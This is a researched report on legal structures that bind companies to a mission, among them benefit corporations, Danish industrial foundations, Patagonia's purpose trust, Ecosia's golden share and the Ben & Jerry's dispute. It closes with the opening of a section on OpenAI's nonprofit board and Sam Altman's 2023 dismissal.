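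Elon Musk's AI company xAI was a benefit corporation for about six months. X.AI Corp. was formed on March 9, 2023, according to SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a page from Nevada's business portal. In April the portal listed only its for-profit articles of incorporation and an initial list, with no mention of benefit status. The Information's *Musk's xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With ‘Positive Impact’ Goal* (2023), the first press report of the status, relied on a filing from late November. Gizmodo quoted the purpose stated in that filing, which was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole".

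Nevada requires more of benefit corporations than Delaware does. They must have an annual outside assessment of their impact and publish a report, as The Decoder noted. xAI never delivered a report, and it ended its benefit status in May 2024, according to Nevada records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. xAI held the status so briefly that it would have owed one report at most, so the missing report matters less than how easily the company could drop the status.

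Few people noticed when xAI stopped being a PBC. In May 2025, a year after the change, Fortune (2025) still listed it among the AI companies that were PBCs. Marc Toberoff, the lawyer representing Musk against OpenAI, also described xAI as a PBC that month. Customers and employees can't be expected to monitor a company's PBC status if even its owner's lawyer can be unaware, a year later, that the company has lost it.

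MediaPost also reports that xAI began running dozens of gas turbines at its Memphis data center a month after it gave up its benefit corporation status. The timing doesn't prove a connection, since a benefit corporation's board could have approved the same turbines after weighing the harm to neighbors against the value of faster AI research. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, has sued the company under the Clean Air Act, a pollution law that applies regardless of a company's charter. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, bought xAI in February 2026.

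Inflection AI, which made the chatbot Pi, was also a PBC in 2023, as *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) mentions. In March 2024 Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff without buying the company, so the duty that bound Inflection's directors did not apply to the work those employees did at Microsoft.

### Is permission enough?

Critics object that the form permits directors to serve the public but does not compel them to. Section 365 is written as a command, yet Dorff and colleagues conclude that boards can ignore it "with little risk of financial liability". Shareholders in a PBC have the same powers as in any other company, so Jill Fisch and Davidoff Solomon, one of Dorff's co-authors, argue that PBCs are unlikely to behave differently. Other scholars add that the business judgment rule already gives directors of ordinary companies enough freedom to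 serve the public, so a well-meaning board gains little by converting.

Defenders of the public benefit corporation argue that a board that wants to serve the public needs to be allowed to do so more than it needs to be forced. *A Strong First Step* (2026) argues that boards that take the balancing duty seriously will consider all the costs and benefits of a decision, not only its effect on profit. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* argues that the form gives AI developers clearer legal standing to put public benefit ahead of shareholders' interests when the two conflict.

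Both sides are right, but about different boards. For a willing board, the permission is real but narrow. It makes little difference to everyday decisions that a judge would have upheld anyway, and matters most when directors want to state their true reasons or choose between buyers. It might also affect decisions less visibly, because a director who wants to raise the public's interests no longer has to present them as a route to profit. No study described here measures that effect.

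Becoming a public benefit corporation does very little to constrain a board that doesn't want to pursue the public benefit, so founders who fear such a board have to add other protections. They can write a stricter duty into the charter, as OpenAI did by requiring directors to consider only its mission on safety questions. They can also change who elects the board. Without such a change, Alder's investors could respond to the delayed drug by electing new directors at the next annual meeting, and the new board could lawfully start selling it after studying the same test results and weighing the same interests.

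## How do foundations control large companies, and how do those companies perform?

An industrial foundation is a self-governing body, without owners or members, that elects a company's directors and usually receives part of its profits. Typically a founder creates it by irrevocably giving it a controlling stake in his business. Some founders do this because they have no suitable heir, others because they fear a takeover or a family quarrel. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) counts about 1,600 Danish companies under such foundations in any given year. It describes preserving the company as the foundation's most important goal. Many foundations also spend their income on science, culture or social projects, but the duty to preserve a company does not require them to run it for the public's benefit.

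### Votes and capital

The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) reports that it holds more than 25% of the shares and more than 70% of the votes in the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Its share of the votes is larger because each of its A shares carries ten times the votes of a B share. If 25 shares in every 100 carry ten votes each and the other 75 carry one, the holder of the 25 has 250 votes out of 325, or 77%. The company can therefore raise a lot of money from outside investors without endangering the foundation's control.

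| Company | Controlling body | Capital | Votes | Who chooses the people in charge of that body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsberg | Carlsberg Foundation | About 30% | About three-quarters | The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters, from among its members |
| Novo Nordisk | Novo Nordisk Foundation | Over 25% | Over 70% | Mostly the sitting board; employees elect some members |
| Zeiss | Carl Zeiss Foundation | 100% | 100% | Two German states, whose science ministers form its administration |
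| Bosch | Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, a partnership of trustees | Almost none | About 93% | The existing partners |

The brewer J.C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 to support science, so he let scientists choose its directors. Its charter requires it to keep at least 51% of the votes in Carlsberg. The charter also required a majority of the capital until 2007, when the foundation relaxed that rule so that Carlsberg could issue more shares.

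The physicist Ernst Abbe founded the Carl Zeiss Foundation in 1889. It owns all of the optics company Zeiss and the glassmaker Schott, and its statute forbids it to sell them. Zeiss raises outside money by listing shares in a subsidiary that makes medical devices on the stock market.

Bosch, the engineering company, almost completely separates ownership from voting control. A charity, the Robert Bosch Stiftung, owns about 94% of the capital but has no votes. The Industrietreuhand, whose partners include current and former Bosch executives, holds nearly all the votes. The charity can spend its dividends on hospitals and schools but cannot change how Bosch makes its money.

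### Survival, debt and profit

The evidence mostly contradicts economists' long-held expectation that foundation-controlled companies would do badly. Their reasons were that nobody on a foundation's board gets rich if the company prospers, no raider can buy control, and in many cases the board picks its own successors.

Thomsen and colleagues compared 394 Danish foundation-owned companies with about 50,000 others between 2003 and 2012. They estimated that 30% of the foundation-owned companies survive past the age of 40, compared with 10% of the others. Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* repeats a more striking claim from the project behind this research, that foundation-owned companies live five times longer than others.

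Both comparisons overstate the advantage of foundation ownership. Founders usually hand over a company when it is already about 30 years old, so companies that failed young are counted only in the other group. Counting from age 30 removes much of this bias but still leaves a large gap. About 70% of the foundation-owned companies alive at 30 survived to 60, compared with 20% of the others. But the foundation-owned companies were also much bigger, averaging 817 employees against 38, and big companies fail less often. The survival advantage persisted among large companies. In a separate test that controlled for size and profitability, however, foundation-owned companies were no less likely than family firms to close or be taken over.

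They also borrow less. Owners' money, including retained profits, financed 52% of their assets, compared with 42% at other companies. After adjusting for size, industry and profitability, the difference was 11 percentage points against all companies and 6 points against family firms. Lower debt makes a company safer in a recession. It may also reflect a constraint, because a foundation that refuses to dilute its control has to fund growth largely from past profits. Patience is the main selling point of foundation ownership, but on an index of long-term behavior that runs from 0 to 1, the foundation-owned companies scored only slightly higher than the others, at 0.48 compared with 0.46. Among large companies, the foundation-owned ones scored lower on the investment part of the index.

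*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on profitability. It covers 296 companies between 2001 and 2020. Of these, 97 were listed companies from around the world in which a foundation was the largest owner and had at least 20% of the votes. The rest were family-owned and investor-owned companies matched to them by industry and size.

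| Measure | Foundation-owned | Matched companies |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets (profit before interest, tax and depreciation, divided by total assets) | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| Tobin's q (market value of the shares plus book value of debt, divided by total assets) | 1.63 | 1.32 |

With controls for debt, growth, age and other factors, foundation-owned companies' advantage in return on assets was 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points. They also kept more of their market value through the 2008 financial crisis. They seem to have cut fewer jobs, although that estimate is statistically weak.

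Founders choose this structure, and few would give a failing company to a foundation, so strong performance may partly reflect which companies they chose. Schröder and Thomsen reply that the foundations in their sample had held their stakes for 44 years on average, and no founder can foresee profits that far ahead. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't address survivorship, since a company that collapsed under its foundation before 2001 never entered the sample. They also found that a company's profitability rose with the share of it that charitable foundations held. Fixed differences between companies can't explain this result, but a foundation may buy more shares because business is good. They conclude that the form is financially competitive where founders choose it, but not inherently superior.

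Foundations, including those of Carlsberg, Lundbeck and Novo Nordisk, paid for part of this research. Other work is less favorable. In *Performance of foundation-owned firms in Germany*, Block, Jarchow and colleagues note that most earlier studies found no significant difference in performance. In their German data, companies under charitable foundations earned less than companies under foundations that support the founder's family, while Schröder and Thomsen found that companies under charitable foundations did at least as well. Giving control to a foundation does not usually seem to ruin a company, but it is still unclear whether it makes one more profitable.

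Profit and survival are weak evidence of whether a company treats the public better. In separate work, Schröder and Thomsen report that foundation-owned companies get higher environmental and social ratings than family firms, and do no worse than companies owned by ordinary investors.

### How the Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced the board

Novo Nordisk makes the diabetes drug Ozempic and the obesity drug Wegovy. It lost its early lead in the American market for the new obesity drugs to Eli Lilly, while pharmacies sold cheaper copies of its products. In May 2025, after a steep fall in the share price, the company announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave. His successor, Mike Doustdar, announced in September that the company would cut about 9,000 of its 78,400 jobs.

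The foundation and the company's board then disagreed about how much to change the board's membership. The chair, Helge Lund, wanted to add a few people with new skills and keep some continuity. The foundation wanted a larger change, made quickly. On October 21 Novo Nordisk (2025) called a special shareholders' meeting and announced that Lund and six other directors would not stand for election. Lund said the board had taken into account that the foundation held a majority of the votes.

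Directors who know they will lose a vote tend to leave first, so the foundation did not have to vote anyone out. Of the eight directors shareholders had elected, only Kasim Kutay stayed. He runs Novo Holdings, the investment company through which the foundation holds its shares. Four directors elected by employees also stayed.

On November 14 the meeting elected four new directors. The new chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, had been Novo Nordisk's chief executive from 2000 to 2016 and had chaired the foundation since 2018. He kept the foundation post, so he now chaired both the company and its controlling owner. He gave up the chair of Novo Holdings and planned to lead the company's board for only two or three years.

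Sørensen's reasons were mostly commercial. BioSpace's *Novo Foundation replaces pharma's board, revealing deep divisions over leadership* reports that he told investors the old board had been too slow to recognize changes in the American market. Fierce Pharma's *Novo Nordisk telegraphs board shake-up* reports that he also called it "a huge failure" that the company had hired so many people and then had to dismiss 9,000. He did not accuse the old directors of neglecting patients or science. Rescuing the business also protects the foundation's research grants, which it pays for out of its income from the company, but a hedge fund with 70% of the votes might have replaced the board for the same commercial reasons.

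The episode is only partial evidence against the theory that foundations are passive owners. Kutay and Sørensen both kept or gained power, although Kutay had sat on the board that the foundation found too slow and Sørensen had chaired the foundation throughout those years.

Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owned 1.6% of Novo Nordisk, abstained on Sørensen's election in November and again on his re-election in March 2026. Chopping (2026), in *Norwegens Staatsfonds enthält sich bei Wiederwahl von Novo-Chairman*, reports that the fund cited concerns about shareholder protection. The abstentions could embarrass Sørensen but not block him, because the foundation had a majority. He had promised to protect all shareholders' interests and to bring more drug industry experience onto the board. In February the company nominated to the board Jan van de Winkel, the head of the biotechnology company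 Genmab, and Ramona Sequeira, a former executive of Takeda and Eli Lilly. By then the shares had lost 49% in a year, according to Jacobsen and Rasmussen, in *Novo Nordisk nomme deux vétérans de l'industrie pharmaceutique*.

Business had partly recovered by the autumn. dpa-AFX's *Novo Nordisk Q3 Adj. Operating Profit Increases, Obesity Sales Up 22%* (2026) reports that third-quarter net profit fell by 16% but the company raised its forecast for the year. Write-downs of 8.7 billion kroner, on an experimental drug and on manufacturing, reduced the reported profit. A pill version of Wegovy brought in 5.4 billion kroner in the quarter, according to Novo Nordisk's *Novo raises full-year outlook on continued GLP-1 momentum*. The company had developed the pill long before the new board arrived, so these results are poor evidence for or against the foundation's intervention.

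Majken Schultz, who chairs the Carlsberg Foundation, told the Danish business newspaper Børsen in June that she would never make a move like Sørensen's. She said the affair had confirmed that her foundation should take the opposite approach (Kongskov (2026), in *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk*). She wanted Carlsberg's board to know the foundation's "red lines" in advance. The two foundations have similar voting power under the same law, so how much a foundation interferes depends heavily on who leads it.

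### Does a foundation answer to anyone?

Critics say that a foundation answers to nobody. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* makes the milder criticism that foundation boards have more autonomy than boards that report to investors, that their members have little financial reason to push for performance, and that enforcement by outside supervisors varies.

Under Danish law, the Danish Business Authority supervises industrial foundations. It keeps a register of them, monitors whether they obey the law and their charters, and can remove board members who seriously breach their duties. Foundations need official consent to change their purpose, and they must publish annual accounts and explain any departure from a national code of good governance. German states also supervise foundations, and Block and colleagues note that a founder's stated purpose is almost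 impossible to change later.

This makes the commitment much harder to undo than that of a public benefit corporation. But supervisors check only whether a foundation's decisions are lawful. If Sørensen's new board turns out worse than the old one, the authority will have no reason to act, and the investors who own most of Novo Nordisk's capital will not have enough votes to intervene.

The people who choose a foundation's board are therefore the more important check. Scientists outside Carlsberg choose the Carlsberg Foundation's directors, and elected governments oversee the Zeiss foundation. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's board and Bosch's Industrietreuhand largely choose their own new members, so the objection is stronger for them.

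It also applies to some extent in Denmark generally, because the same people move among the foundations and their companies. Lars Green, who succeeded Sørensen as chair of Novo Holdings, sat on the boards of the Novo Nordisk Foundation and of two other drug makers with foundation owners, LEO Pharma and Lundbeck, according to Novo Holdings. Jørgensen, the chief executive who lost his job in 2025, will chair Lundbeck (Jæger, *Tidligere Novo-direktør lander ny post*, 2026). Novo Nordisk's departing finance chief will run the Lundbeck Foundation from January 2027 (B.T., *Afgående Novo-direktør skal lede Lundbeckfonden*, 2026). Directors who expect to meet again on other boards may be reluctant to criticize one another, although none of this is improper and a small country has a limited number of people who can run a drug company.

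Some evidence suggests that foundations hold managers to account anyway. Thomsen and colleagues found that a year of losses led to more departures of top managers in foundation-owned companies than in others, especially when compared with family firms. But the difference was not statistically significant among large companies, which are the ones critics usually have in mind.

### Why the form is rare in the United States

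American tax law has discouraged industrial foundations since 1969. Congress suspected that rich families were using charitable foundations to keep control of their companies and avoid tax, while the charities received little money. Section 4943 of the tax code therefore limits a private foundation's "excess business holdings". The foundation and its insiders, such as the founder and close relatives, may together own no more than 20% of a company's voting stock, or 35% if unrelated people effectively control the company.

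Suppose the founder of Alder Medicines leaves 60% of its voting shares to a private foundation, and her daughter already owns 15%. The daughter's shares count toward the 20% limit, so the foundation can keep only 5%. It has five years to dispose of the rest, and the tax authorities can grant five more. If it misses the deadline, it owes an annual tax of 10% of the value of the excess shares, and eventually a tax of 200% if it still keeps them. Such a rule would effectively prohibit the Novo Nordisk Foundation's stake.

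The limit generally does not apply to public charities, which have included OpenAI's nonprofit and the school whose trust controls the chocolate maker Hershey.

Congress created an exception in February 2018 because of the food company Newman's Own. The actor Paul Newman gave the company's profits to charity and left the company to his foundation when he died in 2008. With the extension, the foundation had until November 2018 to give up control. A private foundation may now own a whole business if it holds all the voting stock and did not buy it, and if the business pays the foundation all its net operating income, apart from reasonable reserves. The founder's family may not work for the business or make up most of the foundation's board.

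These conditions suit a salad dressing company that needs little new capital. Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk could not meet them because both have outside shareholders with votes. A young technology company that has to sell voting shares to investors and reinvest all its earnings could not meet them either.

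## How do purpose trusts, golden shares and independent mission boards work?

American founders who want something like a Danish industrial foundation have to use other legal arrangements, because US tax law limits how much of a business a private foundation can own. The clothing maker Patagonia used a purpose trust and a nonprofit. The German search engine Ecosia gave an outside foundation a golden share, and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's relied on a contract with the company that bought it. Of the three, only Ben & Jerry's has been through an open fight over its mission, and its independent directors have mostly lost so far.

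### Why a trust normally needs a beneficiary

In an ordinary trust, the trustee legally owns the property but must use it for someone else, such as a child, who can sue if the trustee wastes it. English judges decided that a private trust without such a person was void. In *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804), a woman had left money for the bishop to spend on whatever "objects of benevolence and liberality" he approved of. The court refused to uphold the trust because nobody could have asked a judge to enforce it. The common law also limited how long private trusts could last, to prevent property from being tied up forever.

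The attorney general can enforce a charitable trust, and the trust can continue indefinitely. But a trust set up to keep a clothing company true to its values usually doesn't count as a charity.

Delaware removed these obstacles by statute. It allows purpose trusts, with an enforcer in place of a beneficiary, and lets a trust that holds shares last forever. But an enforcer is an imperfect substitute for a beneficiary with money at stake, because the enforcer may be a friend of the founder with no personal reason to start an expensive lawsuit.

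### Patagonia's trust and its nonprofit

By 2022, Yvon Chouinard's family company was worth about $3 billion. In *Earth is now our only shareholder*, Chouinard (2022) explains why he decided against selling it or taking it public to raise money for the environment. A buyer might have abandoned the company's values or dismissed its staff, and stock-market investors would have pressed for short-term gains.

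Instead the family separated voting control from most of the ownership. It transferred all the voting stock, 2% of the company, to the Patagonia Purpose Trust, and all the nonvoting stock, the other 98%, to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that funds environmental causes. The trust approves who sits on Patagonia's board and any change to the company's charter, which includes a promise to give away 1% of sales each year. Patagonia is still a for-profit company and a California benefit corporation.

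Each year Patagonia pays out as a dividend whatever it doesn't reinvest or save for emergencies. The company expected this to be about $100 million a year, according to The Washington Times (2022). Holdfast awarded $71 million in grants between September 2022 and January 2024, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How the Head of Holdfast Collective Is Giving Away Patagonia's Profits*. That is less than the projected dividends, but a nonprofit doesn't have to spend a dividend in the year it receives it.

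Holdfast has no votes, so it cannot insist on a dividend. If Patagonia's directors decided to put every dollar into new stores, Holdfast could do little except sue, as the Dodge brothers did. The trust could replace those directors, so choosing the people who run the trust is the most important part of the design.

The Chouinard family makes that choice. It elects and oversees the trust's leadership, has seats on Patagonia's board and guides Holdfast's giving. Fast Company Middle East's *Patagonia reinvents itself again* reports that an independent "protector" must enforce the trust's purpose, and that the trust can remove the chief executive. Patagonia's public explanation leaves out who appoints the protector. If the family does, it chooses both the trustees and the person who is supposed to watch them.

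Fortune (2022) called the usual account of the gift overly altruistic, since the family gave away the profits but kept control. That is true, but it isn't much of a problem while the people in control are the ones who gave up the profits. The risk comes from later generations, who will inherit the influence without having given up anything, and the trust has not yet been tested in that way.

### The tax criticism

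Critics of Patagonia's tax treatment have compared the transfer with a sale and with a taxable gift. Accounting Today's *Patagonia billionaire who gave up company skirts $700M tax hit* estimates that selling the company for $3 billion could have brought a capital gains tax bill of more than $700 million. The law professor Daniel Hemel told the magazine of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, that a gift to an ordinary person would have cost $1.2 billion in gift tax, whereas the Chouinards paid about $17 million (Sierra Club's *How Patagonia Surfed Around Death and Taxes*).

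The family owed that smaller sum, $17.5 million by most accounts, on the voting shares it gave to the trust. It owed nothing on the other 98% because Holdfast is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that can spend without limit on politics. *Have Your Cake and Eat It Too* traces the exemption for gifts to such groups to a 2015 change in the tax code. Holdfast's status also exempts it from the 20% limit on private foundations' business holdings. Ray Madoff, a law professor at Boston College, objected that the rules let rich people opt out of paying for government while deciding for themselves how to spend the money.

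According to the Institute for Policy Studies, a Patagonia spokesperson replied that the family had not asked for a structure that would avoid taxes and that "Patagonia pays its taxes". The $700 million comparison is weak because the family never received $3 billion, and a gift to an ordinary charity would have avoided the same taxes and also earned an income tax deduction, which gifts to Holdfast do not. Hemel stressed that the family was giving up a vast fortune. His stronger complaint is that the family paid little tax while still steering the company and keeping the ability to influence politics through its profits.

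### Ecosia's veto share

Patagonia and Ecosia are both examples of steward ownership, in which people committed to a company's purpose control it but cannot take its wealth for themselves. Ecosia uses a lighter version than Patagonia, which *Steward Ownership Hybrid Structures Beyond Noble Purposes* (Cools and Bueken, 2025) describes as a prominent example of the version in which nonprofit bodies hold the shares.

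Ecosia earns money from search advertising and uses its profits to plant trees. Its founder, Christian Kroll, and his co-owner, Tim Schumacher, wanted to make sure nobody could ever sell it. They considered turning it into a German nonprofit or setting up a foundation, but according to the Purpose Foundation, which promotes steward ownership, neither option was both flexible and secure enough. In 2018 they gave up all economic rights in the company and gave the Purpose Foundation a golden share. In Ecosia's *Trees not profits*, Kroll thanks Schumacher for waiving any right to get his investment back.

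The holder of a golden share can typically block a sale of the company or a change to its rules on profit, according to Commons OS, an online guide to forms of shared ownership. The holder cannot pick the chief executive, set the budget or, in Ecosia's case, order more trees to be planted. If Ecosia's managers planted the wrong trees in the wrong places, or spent most of the revenue on salaries, the foundation that holds its golden share might have no decision to veto.

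The Dutch tax lawyer Ineke Koele calls Ecosia's veto share a "mission lock" and Patagonia's structure an "asset lock" (Koele, in *Stewardship Ownership Foundation*). "Asset lock" seems the closer description of Ecosia's veto too, because the veto is good at keeping the owners from cashing out but does much less to ensure that the company does its environmental work well.

Giving up all economic rights also deters ordinary investors, because a company that will never pay dividends cannot offer them a return. *Golden Shares and Social Enterprise* (Thomas, 2023) examines an American version meant to solve this problem, in which a public benefit corporation gives its managers all the votes, its investors all the economic rights and an independent foundation a veto over critical decisions. Thomas argues that most mission-driven companies stay small because managers fear that investors will abandon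 the purpose, and investors fear that managers will neglect profit. A veto held by a neutral party can reassure both groups, but only about the decisions it covers.

Countries in the European Union have no dedicated legal form for steward ownership, as Triodos' *Characteristics of steward-ownership* notes, so founders adapt existing ones. Germany's governing parties promised in their 2025 coalition agreement to create one, the *Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen*, or company with bound assets. Its owners could control the company but never take its accumulated wealth. The form is still only a proposal, and German founders still rely on foundations and veto shares. A lock set in law would not depend on one small foundation staying solvent and vigilant.

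### A veto for randomly chosen citizens

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, the 2023 paper that recommended benefit corporation status for AI developers, also suggests a more radical structure, in which a purpose trust run by a committee of citizens would hold a golden share in an AI company. The citizens could be drawn at random, so that they represent the public, or elected by stakeholders. The paper defines a golden share as one that can outvote all the others. That is much stronger than Ecosia's veto, since the holder could presumably choose the board.

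The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, published in October 2024, proposes a milder arrangement in which an outside organization committed to certain values would hold a share that it could use only to stop specified violations of the company's mission. The paper also discusses putting a purpose trust in charge of an AI company and describes two practical difficulties. Companies controlled by purpose trusts usually need steady cash flow before they can raise outside money, and AI developers lacked that cash flow. A company that waits too long to adopt the structure may also have powerful investors who object.

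Random selection would make it hard for founders or investors to install their friends as trustees, but the citizens chosen would still depend on the company for information. If its staff said a new model was safe, the trustees would need their own experts and access to the model to check.

### What Ben & Jerry's negotiated

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and combined the business with political campaigning from early on. In 2000 the consumer goods company Unilever bought the business for $43.60 a share, or $326 million in total (Unilever (2000)). The founders would have preferred to stay independent, but they obtained unusual promises in the merger agreement.

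Law Insider reproduces the April 2000 text, which the parties amended that July. The April text set the board at eleven members. Unilever picked one director and the chief executive, who also had a seat. Seven "Class I" seats went to existing directors and people they selected, and a company called Meadowbrook Lane filled two "Class M" seats. Unilever owned all the shares but had to vote for each class's candidates. It could remove a Class I or Class M director only if a majority of that class asked it to in writing.

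The agreement then divided up the decisions.

| Decision | Who had the last word |
|---|---|
| Hiring, paying and dismissing the chief executive | Unilever, after consulting a committee of the board |
| The annual business plan | Unilever, if the two sides could not agree |
| Other financial and operational matters | Unilever |
| The social mission | The board, which had "primary responsibility" |
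| The chief executive's decisions on new products, product standards, marketing and use of the brand name | The board, if a majority reasonably found them inconsistent with the brand's integrity |
| Annual donations | A formula starting at $1.1 million set the amount, and the board divided it among recipients |

The formula was binding for ten years. After that, payments could stop if the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the charity that received much of the money, no longer behaved in a way "reasonably acceptable to Unilever".

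### The West Bank dispute

In May 2021 the independent board of Ben & Jerry's decided that selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank was inconsistent with the brand's integrity. According to the company's *Complaint in Ben Jerrys Homemade Inc. v. Conopco Inc* (2022), Unilever publicly accepted the board's right to make such decisions. As late as April 2022, Unilever acknowledged that Ben & Jerry's "would clearly be harmed if forced to provide a license".

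Two months later Unilever agreed to sell the brand's rights in the region to an Israeli businessman, Avi Zinger, who would keep selling the ice cream in the West Bank. Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever, its parent, in July to stop the deal (Fortune (2022)). The merger agreement let the board stop the chief executive from licensing the brand name, but Unilever had made this deal itself. In August a federal judge refused to halt the sale, and the two sides settled in December.

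The settlement led to further disputes. The independent directors say Unilever failed to pay $2.5 million it owed under the settlement, as well as $2 million a year to support Palestinian almond farmers. In November 2024 they sued again, accusing Unilever of trying to block statements about the war in Gaza. They later added accusations that it had suppressed planned criticism of President Trump and forced out a chief executive who supported the company's activism. Unilever denied the censorship claims and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

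### How the independent directors lost their seats

Unilever spun off its ice cream business in December 2025 as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which now owns Ben & Jerry's. Magnum limited Ben & Jerry's directors to nine years and counted years already served, which ended the terms of three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. By late January, six of the eight board members had gone, and the two who remained had ties to Magnum or Unilever (Bloomberg Government's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026)).

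Nine-year term limits are common in corporate governance, and directors who choose their own successors can easily stay too long. A retroactive limit is harder to defend when the owner imposes it on the directors whose job is to restrain the owner. Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026), a court filing, quotes the merger agreement, which bars the removal of Class I directors unless their colleagues request it in writing. The former directors see the term limit as a way around that ban. BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026) reports that they call the departures a purge, while Unilever calls them a lawful application of the governance rules.

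Magnum has also accused Mittal of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" and of creating a toxic culture, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation and says they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights.

The Ben & Jerry's Foundation joined the main lawsuit in March 2026 after Magnum stopped funding it (Marrow, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*). Magnum said it remained committed to funding the foundation, but in August it announced that it intended to replace the foundation.

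### Who could sue

On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that neither the Class I directors nor the foundation could sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's, as Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports. He therefore dismissed the censorship claims without ruling on whether any censorship took place.

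The plaintiffs had argued that this reading would subordinate the board's "primary" authority over the mission (Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Opposition to TMICC Motion to Dismiss* (2026)). Castel conceded that the clauses giving the board its authority were "in tension" with those limiting the directors' power to sue. But he found that the agreement listed the board's powers exhaustively and that "they do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's" (DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026)).

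The founders had thought about enforcement. Food Online (2000) reported at the time of the sale that two directors would be able to sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it broke the agreement. There were also two Class M seats, so the power probably belonged to those directors and not to the seven who had most of the independent votes. If only two people hold the right to sue, it disappears if they leave or lose interest.

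The former directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue the missed payments on their own behalf, but Magnum's position has grown stronger. Days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new members to its independent board. Cohen said the company had appointed them improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments gave the company the right governance under the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). The April 2000 text lets each class of directors fill its own vacancies, but its rules for the board after the merger don't cover a class with no members left.

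Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum* reports that in October the founders were exploring a plan to separate Ben & Jerry's from Magnum and give its employees a stake. Magnum replied that the brand was not for sale.

### DeepMind's failed attempt

The founders of the AI laboratory DeepMind sold it to Google in 2014, and Google agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the deal. The founders then spent years negotiating for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that their ideas had included a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks in spring 2021. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, Google Brain.

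Ben & Jerry's negotiated its protections before the sale, when its board could still have refused Unilever's offer. DeepMind's founders sought most of theirs after their sale, from an owner that already held all the shares and paid for the research. They could threaten to resign, but they had no promise of independence to sue over. Ben & Jerry's contract at least gave its directors two decades of recognized authority and grounds for a lawsuit that a judge had to consider.

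### How each device fails

Suppose the managers of Alder Medicines want to launch the new drug before scientists have finished studying its side effect. If a purpose trust elects the board, the trustees can dismiss directors who approve the launch, but they may not want to. Trustees who owe their posts to the founder, or who have come to see the business as the managers do, will probably accept the managers' assurances. An enforcer from the same circle won't sue. Outsiders will find it hard to tell this kind of capture from honest agreement.

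A foundation with a golden share like Ecosia's could not stop the launch, because the launch involves neither selling Alder nor changing its charter. The founders could add drug launches to the decisions the foundation can veto, but it would still have to learn of a decision before it could block it. Each addition also makes the company harder to run and finance, and a foundation with little money and no medical staff may approve whatever it receives.

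A mission board like that of Ben & Jerry's might be alert, independent and firmly opposed to the launch and still lose, because the parent company could leave the safety study out of next year's budget and hire a chief executive who favors a quick release. This failure is easier to see, since directors who lose such a fight have good reason to complain in public, but their complaints may only embarrass the parent and don't fund the study.

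The trust would protect Alder's patients most, provided its trustees were independent and paid attention, because only the trust could replace the people making the decision. That power also makes a bad choice of trustees more harmful than a bad choice of veto holder. Trustees who stop caring about patients can replace every director who still does, whereas a passive foundation with a veto leaves Alder's managers as free as they were without it.

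## Why could OpenAI's nonprofit board not make its dismissal of Sam Altman last?

OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal power to dismiss the company's chief executive, and it dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023. Almost every employee then threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them and already supplied OpenAI's computing power. The board gave in, although no judge or shareholder vote had overruled it. Five days after his dismissal, Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board.

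### A company inside a charity

Altman, Elon Musk and several AI researchers founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Its articles of incorporation rule out "the private gain of any person", as quoted in *An Open Letter*, Not For Private Gain's protest against OpenAI's later restructuring.

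OpenAI soon expected to need billions of dollars for computing power. In March 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, a limited partnership called OpenAI LP, which could take money from investors and give employees a stake. The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership. OpenAI (2019) explained that the partnership's main fiduciary duty was to advance the aims of the "OpenAI Charter", a public statement of principles rather than a legal charter. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that this duty came first, even if it cost them their whole stake.

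Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation would have had trouble making that promise, as the founders of craigslist discovered. But Delaware lets partnerships and limited liability companies (LLCs) rewrite their managers' duties by contract. By 2023 OpenAI ran its business through an LLC whose operating agreement put the duty to the mission above "any obligation to generate a profit", as Not For Private Gain notes. The agreement also warned investors that the company might never make a profit and advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

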